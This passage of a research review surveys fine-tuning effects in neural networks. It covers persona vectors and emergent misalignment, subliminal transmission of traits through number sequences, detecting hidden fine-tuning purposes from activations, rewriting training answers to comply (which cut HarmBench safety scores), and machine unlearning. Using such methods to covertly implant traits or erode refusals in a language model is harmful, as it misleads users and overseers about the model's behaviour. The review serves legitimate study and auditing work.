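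The shift along the direction therefore tracks the trait, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Comparing two datasets also can't show how accurately the projection predicts the trait in general. Su and colleagues calculated the projection from the fine-tuned model's activations, so it measures a change that has already happened.

*Persona Vectors* proposed predicting a dataset's effect before training on it by projecting the dataset onto the direction. This method had mixed results in Kowal and colleagues' retraining tests.

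Su and colleagues also argue that malicious character, not incorrect content, is the main cause of emergent misalignment. Their models trained on incorrect advice showed almost no misalignment and lost some general knowledge, while those trained on malicious answers kept their knowledge. But the malicious answers openly show the behaviour being tested for, so it is less surprising that they cause misalignment than that insecure code does. The test counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or unethical acts, as misalignment. Other researchers have produced broadly misaligned models by fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice, so incorrect advice is sometimes enough.

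The name of a direction can also mislead. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) applies seven existing trait directions to models fine-tuned on human-written answers. These models shifted by 2.4 standard deviations towards "impolite", 2.1 towards "apathetic" and 1.5 towards "evil". The "impolite" direction scored 0.98 at picking out contemptuous answers, on a measure where chance gives 0.5. The reverse of the "sycophantic" direction scored only 0.57 at picking out answers that centred on disagreeing with the user. A shift towards "evil" is therefore weak evidence of malice until someone checks what the direction responds to in that model.

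Which layers are fine-tuned may also matter. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) restricts fine-tuning to three consecutive layers or blocks at a time. An unsafe persona learned on one subject spread more strongly to other subjects when the updated layers were earlier in the network.

### Changes that any fine-tuning would cause

Some of the change after fine-tuning has little to do with the content of the data. Hunter and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models on 24 traits, one trait at a time with 50 examples each, and measuring how the other traits changed. They also fine-tuned each model on three datasets that demonstrated no particular trait.

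In Qwen3.5-9B, training on the neutral datasets shifted traits about half as much as training on an unrelated trait typically did. Across the three models, the average effect of training on other traits predicted the side effects of training on a new one, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The changes in Qwen3.5-9B generally made it more like its base model, as if almost any fine-tuning undid part of its earlier training as an assistant.

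These measurements come from the models' answers, and each trait had only one run per model and method. They are still a strong reason to include a neutral dataset of the same size and format when measuring shifts along a persona vector.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can change a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training data. Suppose every example in a dataset is about baking cakes. Making baking words slightly more likely in every context lowers the loss on all the examples, and the dataset has no other text on which this would raise the loss. The model can therefore learn a constant shift in its activations, which also appears when it processes text about football.

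Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for this shift in 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from artificial documents, six had been trained on bad advice that caused emergent misalignment, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

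For each model, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two versions' middle-layer activations. To interpret these differences, they inserted a difference into the model while it processed a simple prompt and recorded which words became likely. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions.

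Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Adding the difference also made the models write text that resembled the data. One model fine-tuned on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with what looked like a cake recipe.

To check that the interpretation did not depend on their own judgement, Minder and colleagues gave the activation results to GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning was for. With five questions to each pair of models, GPT-5 identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the fine-tuned models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. This supports Kempf and colleagues' suggestion that a model's internals can reveal changes that do not show in its answers.

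Minder and colleagues also tested how the shift affects text prediction by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with those of the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models. It improved predictions of ordinary text in Qwen3 1.7B and a small Llama model, as one would expect if the shift were a form of overfitting. It did not improve them in Gemma 3 1B, whose activations had changed so much during fine-tuning that replacing them along other directions also caused damage.

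### How added text weakens the trace

If the constant shift arises because the dataset is so uniform, adding ordinary text should reduce it. Minder and colleagues mixed different amounts of web text into a set of 40,000 fine-tuning documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 web samples, one for every ten fine-tuning documents, already weakened the trace considerably.

In Llama 3.2 1B, this small addition reduced the trace to the level of the unmodified model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the trace faded more gradually as the amount of web text rose, and learning of the false facts declined less. Some relevant words were still detectable in Qwen even with twice as much web text as fine-tuning data.

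A missing trace doesn't show that the model failed to learn from the data. In Qwen and Gemma, adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data seems to have removed much of the constant shift in activations while leaving most of the new facts in place. Training on ordinary text penalizes a model for producing baking words everywhere, so it has to learn when they are appropriate. A developer who looked only at activations on unrelated text might miss what the model had learned.

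The result also limits what researchers can conclude from models fine-tuned on a single subject, because methods that work well on these models may do much worse after fine-tuning on varied data. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Minder and colleagues found that the narrow subject still dominated the difference between the fine-tuned chat model and the base model, even though that difference included all the chat training.

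### Deleting examples compared with rewriting them

To reverse an unwanted shift, a developer can delete the examples that caused it or change what the model learns from them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these options on the same examples in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They targeted abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

They used influence functions to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by how much each should increase abstention. They then took the 1,600 highest-ranked or 1,600 lowest-ranked examples, 2.5% of the data, and made one of these changes:

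- They deleted the examples.
- They doubled the examples' weight.
- They kept the questions but replaced the answers with refusals.
- They kept the questions but replaced the answers with statements agreeing to help.

Four models were retrained from their original weights, with the same data order each time. Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and did no better than making the same changes to random examples. Rewriting the answers as refusals had the largest effect. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

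| Model | Original data | Random answers rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

In three of the four models, rewriting the lowest-ranked examples worked best. The original answers in these examples were often confident when they should not have been, so each rewrite replaced a bad example with a good one, as swapping answers did in Goodfire's experiment. Deletion leaves 62,400 other examples, many of which may train the model to do the same thing.

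The gains were largest for the kinds of unanswerable question that Luo and colleagues had used to rank the data, and the models did not refuse everything. But for OLMo 2 7B, rewriting the lowest-ranked examples reduced justified abstentions from 77.0% to 67.7% of all abstentions.

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B, with a new ranking. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the model trained on the original data scored 84.1 out of 100 for safety:

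| Change to 1,600 examples | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Given double weight | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Rewritten to comply | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Rewriting the answers to comply had by far the largest effect. But rewriting random examples lowered the score by 21 points, about half the drop from rewriting the highest-ranked ones, so much of the effect came from the new answers regardless of which questions they belonged to. The choice of examples mattered more for abstention. In OLMo 2 7B, rewriting random answers raised abstention by 3.3 points, while rewriting the lowest-ranked ones raised it by 16.4.

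The experiment gives only indirect evidence about representations. Luo and colleagues trained a probe to find a direction for unanswerable questions and projected the training examples onto it. Influential examples scored higher than average but were not the most extreme. Choosing examples by projection alone worked much less well when the new answers were refusals, probably because many of the top-scoring examples already contained refusals. Luo and colleagues did not compare the activations of the retrained models, so it is unknown whether rewriting moved the models along this direction.

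### Number sequences that transmit a trait

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that have no visible connection to the training data, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

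*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and that researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models. It occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how numbers can carry the trait. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations by a nearly constant vector $v$. This vector makes the teacher favor owls in conversations about animals, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. An identical student can most easily reproduce those numbers by learning the same vector.

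A simplified calculation shows why. Let $u$ be the shift that the student has learned so far. For small shifts, the mismatch between the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next number is approximately

$$\tfrac12(v-u)^\top F(v-u),$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction of activation affects those probabilities. At the start $u=0$, and the mismatch falls fastest in the direction $Fv$. Because $v^\top Fv$ is never negative, a small step in that direction never moves the student away from $v$. It moves the student towards $v$ whenever the teacher's shift affects the numbers at all. The mismatch disappears when $u=v$, even though no number has anything to do with owls.

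The student is trained only on sampled numbers, not the teacher's probabilities, so the signal is noisy. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually use tens of thousands of examples. It also finds that correcting for the distortion from $F$ recovers the teacher's direction much more accurately.

Blank and colleagues found that as students trained, their activation shift became closely aligned with the teacher's. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine stayed near 0.1. They also tested their explanation by intervening on both models. Adding the student's shift to the original model produced the trait without fine-tuning, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. When they removed $v$ from the teacher while it generated the numbers, its students acquired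 almost none of the trait. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation between a persona vector and a trait rating, because they show that the shift causes much of the behaviour.

The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired the preferences that steering could produce in the original Qwen model. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, neither steering nor the number sequences had any effect. Students could learn even a random vector from a steered teacher, but it didn't give them a recognisable trait.

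### From numbers to images

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait learned from numbers also changes how a model represents pictures. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes text and images in the same language model. They trained 30 main students on 100,000 number sequences each, with five seeds for each of three animals (owls, cats and eagles) and three colours (crimson, teal and purple).

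For each trait, they calculated a direction $d_t$ from the original model's average representation of other images in the category to its average representation of images of the trait. They then measured how far 160 unrelated images, such as scenes and clouds, had moved along it:

$$\Delta_t=\frac{(\bar h_S-\bar h_{\mathrm{ref}})^\top d_t}{\|d_t\|^2}.$$

Here $\bar h_S$ is the average representation of the unrelated images in the student, and $\bar h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is their average representation in the original model. For example, a value of 100% would mean that the average had moved the whole distance towards cats.

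The 30 trait students shifted by an average of 5.44%. Five neutral students, trained on numbers from a teacher given no instruction, shifted by −0.08%, so training on numbers alone does not cause the shift. Each trait student also shifted towards its own trait compared with students of other traits in the same category. With only 10,000 sequences, the average shift was 0.81%.

Much of the change was again a constant vector. Amjith and colleagues measured this vector on text, and adding it to every token in the original model moved the images about twice as far as fine-tuning had. The direction mainly represented the subject, not the teacher's attitude to it. Students moved towards owls or crimson about as far when their teachers were told to hate them as when their teachers were told to love them.

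A shift in representation did not always change the images a system produced. Amjith and colleagues used the students to process prompts for an image generator. Students of teachers that preferred an animal made the generator draw that animal more often. With cat students, the share of cats drawn in response to "My favorite animal." rose by 5.7 percentage points. Colour students' representations had shifted as much as animal students' had, but their colours appeared hardly any more often. A small change across the whole prompt can alter which animal the generator draws, but changing an object's colour seems to require a concentrated change at the word for that object.

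Researchers disagree about how common subliminal learning is outside these experiments. Most of the studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small, restricted update to them. Blank and colleagues found that traits transferred only with this method, not when they trained all the weights. Transfer also required an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, because otherwise a few very large gradients outweighed the signal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also reports no effect from training all the weights.

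Amjith and colleagues got a different result in their vision-language model. The average image shift stayed positive when they raised the update's rank to 32 times the usual value. When they trained all the language-model weights in two cat students, the share of cat pictures rose by 21.4 points, compared with 9.9 points for the low-rank students on the same prompt. Two students are too few to settle the question, but they show that a low-rank update is not always necessary.

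## How a representation shift shows up in later behaviour

A shift in representation changes a model's behaviour immediately if the prediction head turns it into different answers. If the answers stay the same, the shift is latent when further training would make the model behave differently as a result. It is harmless when later training does not use the directions that changed, or when the representation has only rotated and the head has rotated with it. The same shift can therefore affect performance on one later task but not another.

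A shift that changes a model's behaviour is easy to miss if it affects few inputs. Dolgova and Stich compared the predictions of unlearned and retrained image classifiers one example at a time. After gradient ascent or random relabelling, the two models disagreed more on images closer to the forget set. An average over the test set can hide this disagreement, because most test images may be far from the deleted ones.

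### Same answers from different features

Suppose that two models were supposed to forget leopards. Each represents a photograph with two numbers and gives a single score for "tiger":

| | Leopard photograph | Tiger photograph | Head | Score for each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Unlearned model | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The retrained model represents the two animals identically. The unlearned model still represents them differently, but its head adds the two numbers, so we can't tell the models apart by testing these scores.

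Suppose someone trains both heads for one step on the leopard photograph, with the label "not a tiger". If the step size times the gradient is 0.5, the step subtracts half of the leopard's representation from each head. The retrained model's head becomes (0.5, 0), and both of its scores fall to 0.5. The unlearned model's head becomes (0.5, 1), so the leopard's score falls to 0.5 while the tiger's stays at 1. After one step, the unlearned model distinguishes leopards from tigers again, which the retrained model cannot do with any head.

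Dolgova and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training the head on example $x_i$ changes the scores for $x_j$ by $-\eta K_{ij}g_i$, where $K_{ij}=\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x_j)$ is an entry of the Gram matrix, here without centring. If the two models start with equal outputs, they also have the same gradient $g_i$. After the step, their scores for $x_j$ therefore differ by

$$-\eta\,(K^{\mathrm{retr}}_{ij}-K^{\mathrm{unl}}_{ij})\,g_i.$$

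Squaring this difference, dividing by $\eta^2\|g_i\|^2$ and adding up all pairs of examples gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{\|f^{+i}_{\mathrm{retr}}(x_j)-f^{+i}_{\mathrm{unl}}(x_j)\|^2}{\eta^2\|g_i\|^2}=\sum_{i,j}\left(K^{\mathrm{retr}}_{ij}-K^{\mathrm{unl}}_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where $f^{+i}$ is a model after one step on example $i$.

In the example, every entry of the retrained model's Gram matrix is 1, while the unlearned model's matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Two entries differ by 1, so the right-hand side is 2. On the left-hand side, a step on the leopard makes the two models' tiger scores differ by 0.5, which contributes $0.5^2/0.5^2=1$. A step on the tiger does the same to the leopard scores, so the total is 2.

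The models still agree after every possible step of this kind only if their Gram matrices are equal. A rotation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so it doesn't cause disagreement when ordinary gradient descent updates the head. If both models are already almost certain of the training label, the gradient is small and the step barely changes either of them. Such certainty is unlikely in relearning, where the new labels contradict the models' current predictions.

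The result covers a single training step that changes only the head. Longer training could remove some of the differences that the first step creates. If an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other, any head for the first has an exact equivalent for the second, and the two models may differ only in how fast they learn. A lasting difference is more likely when one representation lacks information that the other contains, as in the example.

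### How tightly outputs constrain features

Much of a real classifier's representation may have no effect on its scores. ViT-Tiny's last layer has 192 dimensions, but CIFAR-100 has only 100 classes, so the representation could change in at least 92 dimensions without altering any score. Dolgova and colleagues show how quickly further training reduces the room for such changes. A difference that has no effect under the current head will still have none after an update on an example only if it is orthogonal to that example's representation. Once the examples' representations span the whole space, no difference can remain without effect through an update on each of them.

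Language models have less freedom of this kind, because their vocabulary usually has many more tokens than their representation has dimensions. According to *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map must connect their final representations. The theorem requires the representations and the token vectors in the head to use all the available dimensions.

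Two models can have very different representations if their output probabilities are nearly, but not exactly, equal. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models in which each group of inputs lies close to the vector for its correct label, but the groups are arranged differently in each model. As the label vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers and their probabilities converge. The representations do not change, and no linear map converts one model's representations into the other's. The researchers also found substantial differences between the representations of CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed about equally well. Since the outputs of a retrained model and an unlearned one never match exactly, close agreement between them is weak evidence that the models have the same features.

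Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how much a network's hidden representations can vary while it still solves its task. They used two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. In one case, they chose weights that solved a classification task perfectly while arranging the hidden representations of the items in the shape of an elephant. Such arrangements were still possible when the network had to generalise well or tolerate noise in its inputs, but not when it had to tolerate noise in its weights, because it then needed a representation that reflected the structure of the task. Simulations with nonlinear networks gave similar results.

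Further training also changes the weights, so perturbing them slightly might reveal latent differences that another set of test images would miss. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar performance on every task derived from them, whereas similar performance on one task may come from representations that discard different information.

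### Relearning from half of the deleted images

Dolgova and colleagues tested whether latent differences matter in the ViT-Tiny models from their main experiment. They froze each model's representation and replaced its head with a new one trained from random weights. In an earlier test, with new heads trained only on the retain set, every method had scored 0% on the forgotten classes. This time, they added half of the forget set to the training data and tested the heads on the whole forget set.

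After relearning, the models no longer had similar accuracy. In general, the more a method's features on the forget set differed from those of the retrained models, the more its accuracy differed too. Representation unlearning, which had come closest to retraining on the standard accuracy tests, now had one of the largest gaps. The full-data model and influence unlearning formed a separate cluster. Their representations probably still contained features that made the forgotten classes easy to recover.

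An unlearned model that relearns the classes better than a retrained model may still contain information from the deleted images. If it relearns them worse, it may have lost features that retraining would have kept or created. A privacy audit that tests only for successful relearning would detect the remaining information but miss the lost features.

Fine-tuning a language model, even on harmless text, can also bring back material it had unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how unlearned models tend to recover the target content after such training, whereas a model retrained without that content ideally would not. A developer who processes deletion requests one after another faces a related risk, because each update starts from the previous unlearned model.

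### Transfer to flowers and pets

A latent difference can also affect tasks unrelated to the deleted data. Dolgova and colleagues trained new heads on the frozen representations to recognise flowers in Flowers-102 and cat and dog breeds in Oxford-IIIT Pets. The table gives the results for flowers, where the discrepancy is the score for missing features.

| Model | Feature discrepancy | Accuracy (%) |
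|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29 |
| Full data | 0.049 | 89.71 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.61 |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.49 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00 |
| Random relabelling | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Deleting a fifth of CIFAR-100 and retraining did not make the representation worse for classifying flowers, but most of the unlearning methods did. Random relabelling lowered accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. Across the eight methods, discrepancy from the retrained model and accuracy on flowers have a correlation of about −0.89. NegGrad+ is the clearest exception, since it lacks more of the retrained model's features than SalUn does but transfers better. The general relationship also held for pets.

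After influence unlearning, the model transferred almost as well as a retrained one, although it had forgotten nothing. A good transfer score therefore shows only that the update left useful features intact, and is not evidence that the deletion worked.

The correlation also has an explanation that does not depend on deletion. The models' pretrained starting weights probably provided many features that help with flowers. Any careless update could damage those features, which would both raise the discrepancy and lower accuracy. Dolgova and colleagues put the missing features back to test whether their absence caused the drop in accuracy.

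### Adding and removing features

The intervention uses the same principal components as the discrepancy measure. A component with direction $v_i$ and response $r_i$ contributes the term $r_iv_i^\top$ to the centred representation. Dolgova and colleagues paired each unlearned model with the retrained model that had the same seed and changed the unlearned representation in three ways:

- **Ablation** subtracts $r_iv_i^\top$ for a feature that the retrained models lack.
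- **Injection** takes the response $r_j$ of a missing feature from the retrained model and adds it to the unlearned representation as an extra coordinate. This adds exactly $r_jr_j^\top$ to the centred Gram matrix.
- **Substitution** removes an unwanted response and puts a missing one in the direction it occupied.

In the leopard example, ablating the unlearned model's only component moves both photographs to (0.5, 0.5). Their scores remain 1, but a step on the leopard now lowers both equally, as it does in the retrained model.

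Dolgova and colleagues applied these corrections to roughly a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the measured discrepancy, training a new head each time. For SalUn, a method that updates only selected weights, injecting missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and pets. Substitution also substantially reduced the gap after relearning. They found similar trends for three other methods. The relearning results also held on forget images they had not used to build the intervention.

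The transfer control injected the same number of random responses and did not produce the same improvement. The relearning control kept the ablations but replaced the injected features with random responses. With SalUn, this control still helped, though less than the targeted correction, so removing unwanted features accounts for part of the effect. With AMUN, the targeted correction narrowed the gap, while the control widened it.

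These experiments are much better evidence of causation than the correlations, because the researchers changed the features and then observed the effect. But the random control for transfer is weak. Each random response is a projection of the unlearned model's own activations, so it gives a linear head no new information, whereas a targeted response comes from a second network and may add some. A stricter control would inject features from the retrained model that the unlearned model already had. If those did not help, the benefit would clearly come from restoring what was missing.

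Freezing the representation lets the tests measure its features separately from the old head, but the results may not carry over when developers fine-tune all the weights, as many do. Full fine-tuning could rebuild some missing features or damage others. Injection is not a practical repair because it requires a retrained model, which unlearning is meant to make unnecessary.

### When an upstream deletion reaches a downstream model

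Latent differences matter most when someone else does the later training. A company may retrain its base model after a deletion when other developers have already fine-tuned products from the old version. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) model such arrangements as a graph that links datasets and models to what developers build from them. They point out that a downstream developer may be unable to reverse the effects of an upstream change. In one of their case studies, making an upstream model satisfy a fairness criterion changed the tradeoff between fairness and performance downstream, even when the downstream developer used a different criterion.

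Struckman (2025), in *When Should Model Updates Propagate?*, asked which upstream deletions require a downstream developer to retrain as well. The thesis used two image tasks, recognising dog breeds and plane manufacturers. Whether a deletion had a meaningful effect on the fine-tuned model depended strongly on how the deleted data related to the downstream task.

Struckman then looked for a way to predict this without retraining the downstream model. Three kinds of measure were inadequate on their own:

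- accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall
- divergence between the models' outputs
- similarity between their embeddings, meaning their representations of the images

The first two can fail because different features can produce the same outputs. Embedding similarity, like CKA, may barely change when a model loses a distinction that a particular task needs.

Struckman's own metric fits a Gaussian mixture to the embeddings, which describes them as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre, spread and share of the points. Comparing the mixtures from before and after a deletion could reveal that two groups of dogs have merged, even if most images have kept their relative positions. With high accuracy and recall, the metric identified the deletions that required downstream retraining, without needing access to the retrained downstream models.

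This is promising for developers, who could check a new base model before paying for another round of fine-tuning. But both tasks involve distinguishing similar-looking categories in photographs, so the result may not apply to language models. The metric predicts an effect on behaviour, but a downstream model made from the old base still descends from the deleted data. If the law required the deletion, unchanged behaviour may not settle whether that model is acceptable.

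### Deleting classes to improve transfer

An upstream deletion can also make downstream models better. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, measured how each class in ImageNet affects image classifiers that people later adapt to other tasks. Deleting one class at a time would have revealed little, because ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog and the others can make up for a missing one. The researchers instead trained 7,540 models, each without a random subset of the classes, and adapted them to the target task. The influence of class $C$ on a target image $t$ is

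$$\mathrm{Infl}[C\to t]=\mathbb{E}[f(t;S)\mid C\subset S]-\mathbb{E}[f(t;S)\mid C\not\subset S],$$

where $S$ is the set of classes in the training data and $f(t;S)$ is the probability that the adapted model gives the correct answer. The main experiments froze the representation and trained only a new head, so any change in accuracy came from the features.

For CIFAR-10, the most helpful ImageNet classes included "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse", which correspond to animals in the target task. Removing the most helpful classes reduced accuracy far more than removing random ones. The most harmful classes included "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle", and removing those raised accuracy above the level reached with all of ImageNet. Removing harmful classes improved average accuracy on 10 of 11 target tasks, though by less than one percentage point on five of them. The table shows six of the tasks,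 and its last column is for models trained only on ImageNet classes that the researchers picked by hand as relevant.

| Target task | All of ImageNet | Harmful classes removed | Hand-picked classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 83.4 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
| Cars | 39.6 | 40.6 | 21.7 |
| Birdsnap | 38.4 | 39.2 | 26.7 |
| Flowers | 82.9 | 82.9 | not tested |

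The improvements may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues tried removing different numbers of classes and report the best result. The low scores for hand-picked classes show that deleting too much hurts performance. A classifier trained only on relevant classes has far fewer images to learn from, and classes that look unrelated may still help it learn useful edges, colours and shapes. For example, the class "rapeseed" helped with CIFAR-10 images that had similar yellow-green colours.

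A class that helps on average can still harm particular predictions. "Sorrel horse" was among the most helpful classes for CIFAR-10 as a whole, but it made the adapted model more likely to mistake one dog for a horse. When Jain and colleagues removed the class and retrained, the model recognised the dog more often. Average downstream accuracy can therefore hide both the benefits and the damage of deleting upstream data.

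### Why related classes matter

*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why related classes help. It analyses a two-layer network after one gradient step, in the limit where the numbers of training examples, input dimensions and hidden neurons all grow in proportion. In this limit, the features consist mainly of a part that comes from the random starting weights and a part that comes from training.

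For two classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$, the trained part depends on the direction

$$\beta=\frac1n X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the $n$ training inputs and $y$ lists their labels. If the classes are equally large, $\beta$ points from the average input of one class towards that of the other. The trained part of the features for a new input $x$ depends on $x$ only through the projection $\beta^\top x$.

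Suppose a network learns to tell cars from lorries. If two photographs of flowers have the same projection onto the direction it learns, training gives them the same features, and only the random part can separate them. Adding another pair of classes adds another direction, which helps tell flowers apart only if different flowers have different projections onto it.

Related data can have drawbacks too. When a new class lies further along $\beta$, its members cluster more tightly. Two new classes move apart if they lie on opposite sides of the boundary between the training classes, but they become harder to separate if they lie on the same side. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs might separate lions from wolves but represent wolves and foxes more similarly.

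Yoo and colleagues tested the predictions on deeper image networks using photographs of cars, birds, products and clothing. They checked how often an image from an unseen class had a nearest neighbour of the same class. Training on the matching subject gave better results than training on other subjects in 29 of 32 experiments. Adding all of ImageNet's classes was not clearly better than adding only the related ones.

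These results fit Struckman's finding that the effect of a deletion depends on how the data relate to the task. They fit less well with Jain and colleagues' results on hand-picked subsets, where classes that seemed irrelevant mattered a lot. The two studies used different training sets and tasks, and a person's idea of a related class may not match the directions a network uses. The theory also covers only a single training step, so it cannot describe features that build up across many layers and steps.

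### Early exposure and later forgetting

Some changes to pretraining data have no visible effect even after the first round of further training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained language models in three stages. They pretrained the models on web text, trained them on a specialised dataset, and then fine-tuned them on different data, as a downstream user might. In the main case, the second stage taught music and the third taught chemistry. They tested whether mixing some of the music data into pretraining would help the models retain the music material after the chemistry stage.

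The researchers varied how much of the music dataset 135-million-parameter models saw during pretraining, from none of it to one full pass. They continued the second stage of training until the loss on held-out music data stopped improving, at which point all the models had nearly the same loss on music. The benefit of early exposure appeared only after identical fine-tuning on chemistry, when the models that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it.

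Those models had also seen more music in total. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass through the music data and varied only how they split it between the first two stages. Moving more of the music into pretraining raised the loss immediately after the second stage but lowered it after the chemistry training, so timing mattered as well as amount. The best split depends on whether a developer cares more about performance at release or after other people have fine-tuned the model.

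Early exposure also gave better tradeoffs in three other sequences of tasks, including some where the second stage taught the model to follow instructions. The general pattern held for models with a billion parameters. In the smaller models, mixing a little of the original web text into the second stage added to the benefit, as did using dropout in that stage to randomly switch off parts of the network.

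Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network. In such a network, the strength of a feature is the product $ab$ of one weight from each layer. If the data call for a strength of $s$, and the input varies along that feature with variance $c$, training changes the weights at the rates

$$\dot a=c\,(s-ab)\,b,\qquad \dot b=c\,(s-ab)\,a.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, neither can grow. A model pretrained without music therefore has no specialised music feature. It can learn music only by changing features that music shares with other subjects, and chemistry training then overwrites those changes. If pretraining includes some music, the specialised feature can form early, and the second stage strengthens it. During the chemistry stage, the inputs do not vary along the music feature, so $c$ is zero and the feature's weights do not change.

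A small share of specialised data early in training can be enough for a model to learn a feature. If the feature has strength $\beta$ in the specialised data, mixing in a fraction $\alpha$ of that data gives it an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. For example, a feature with a strength of 50 would have an effective strength of 0.5 at a mix of 1%, and the model would learn it if 0.5 exceeded the threshold set by the length of pretraining.

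The account fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that models pretrained on filtered text were slow to learn the missing knowledge. But real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so a missing feature would probably still grow, but slowly. Subjects also overlap, so some chemistry text could change features that the model uses for music.

Feng and colleagues measured losses, so their experiments confirm the predicted pattern of forgetting but don't show that the language models have specialised features. A direct test would compare the features of models with and without early exposure while the two groups still have equal loss on music. The experimenter could then ablate the features found only in the models with early exposure and check whether this removes their advantage after the chemistry training.
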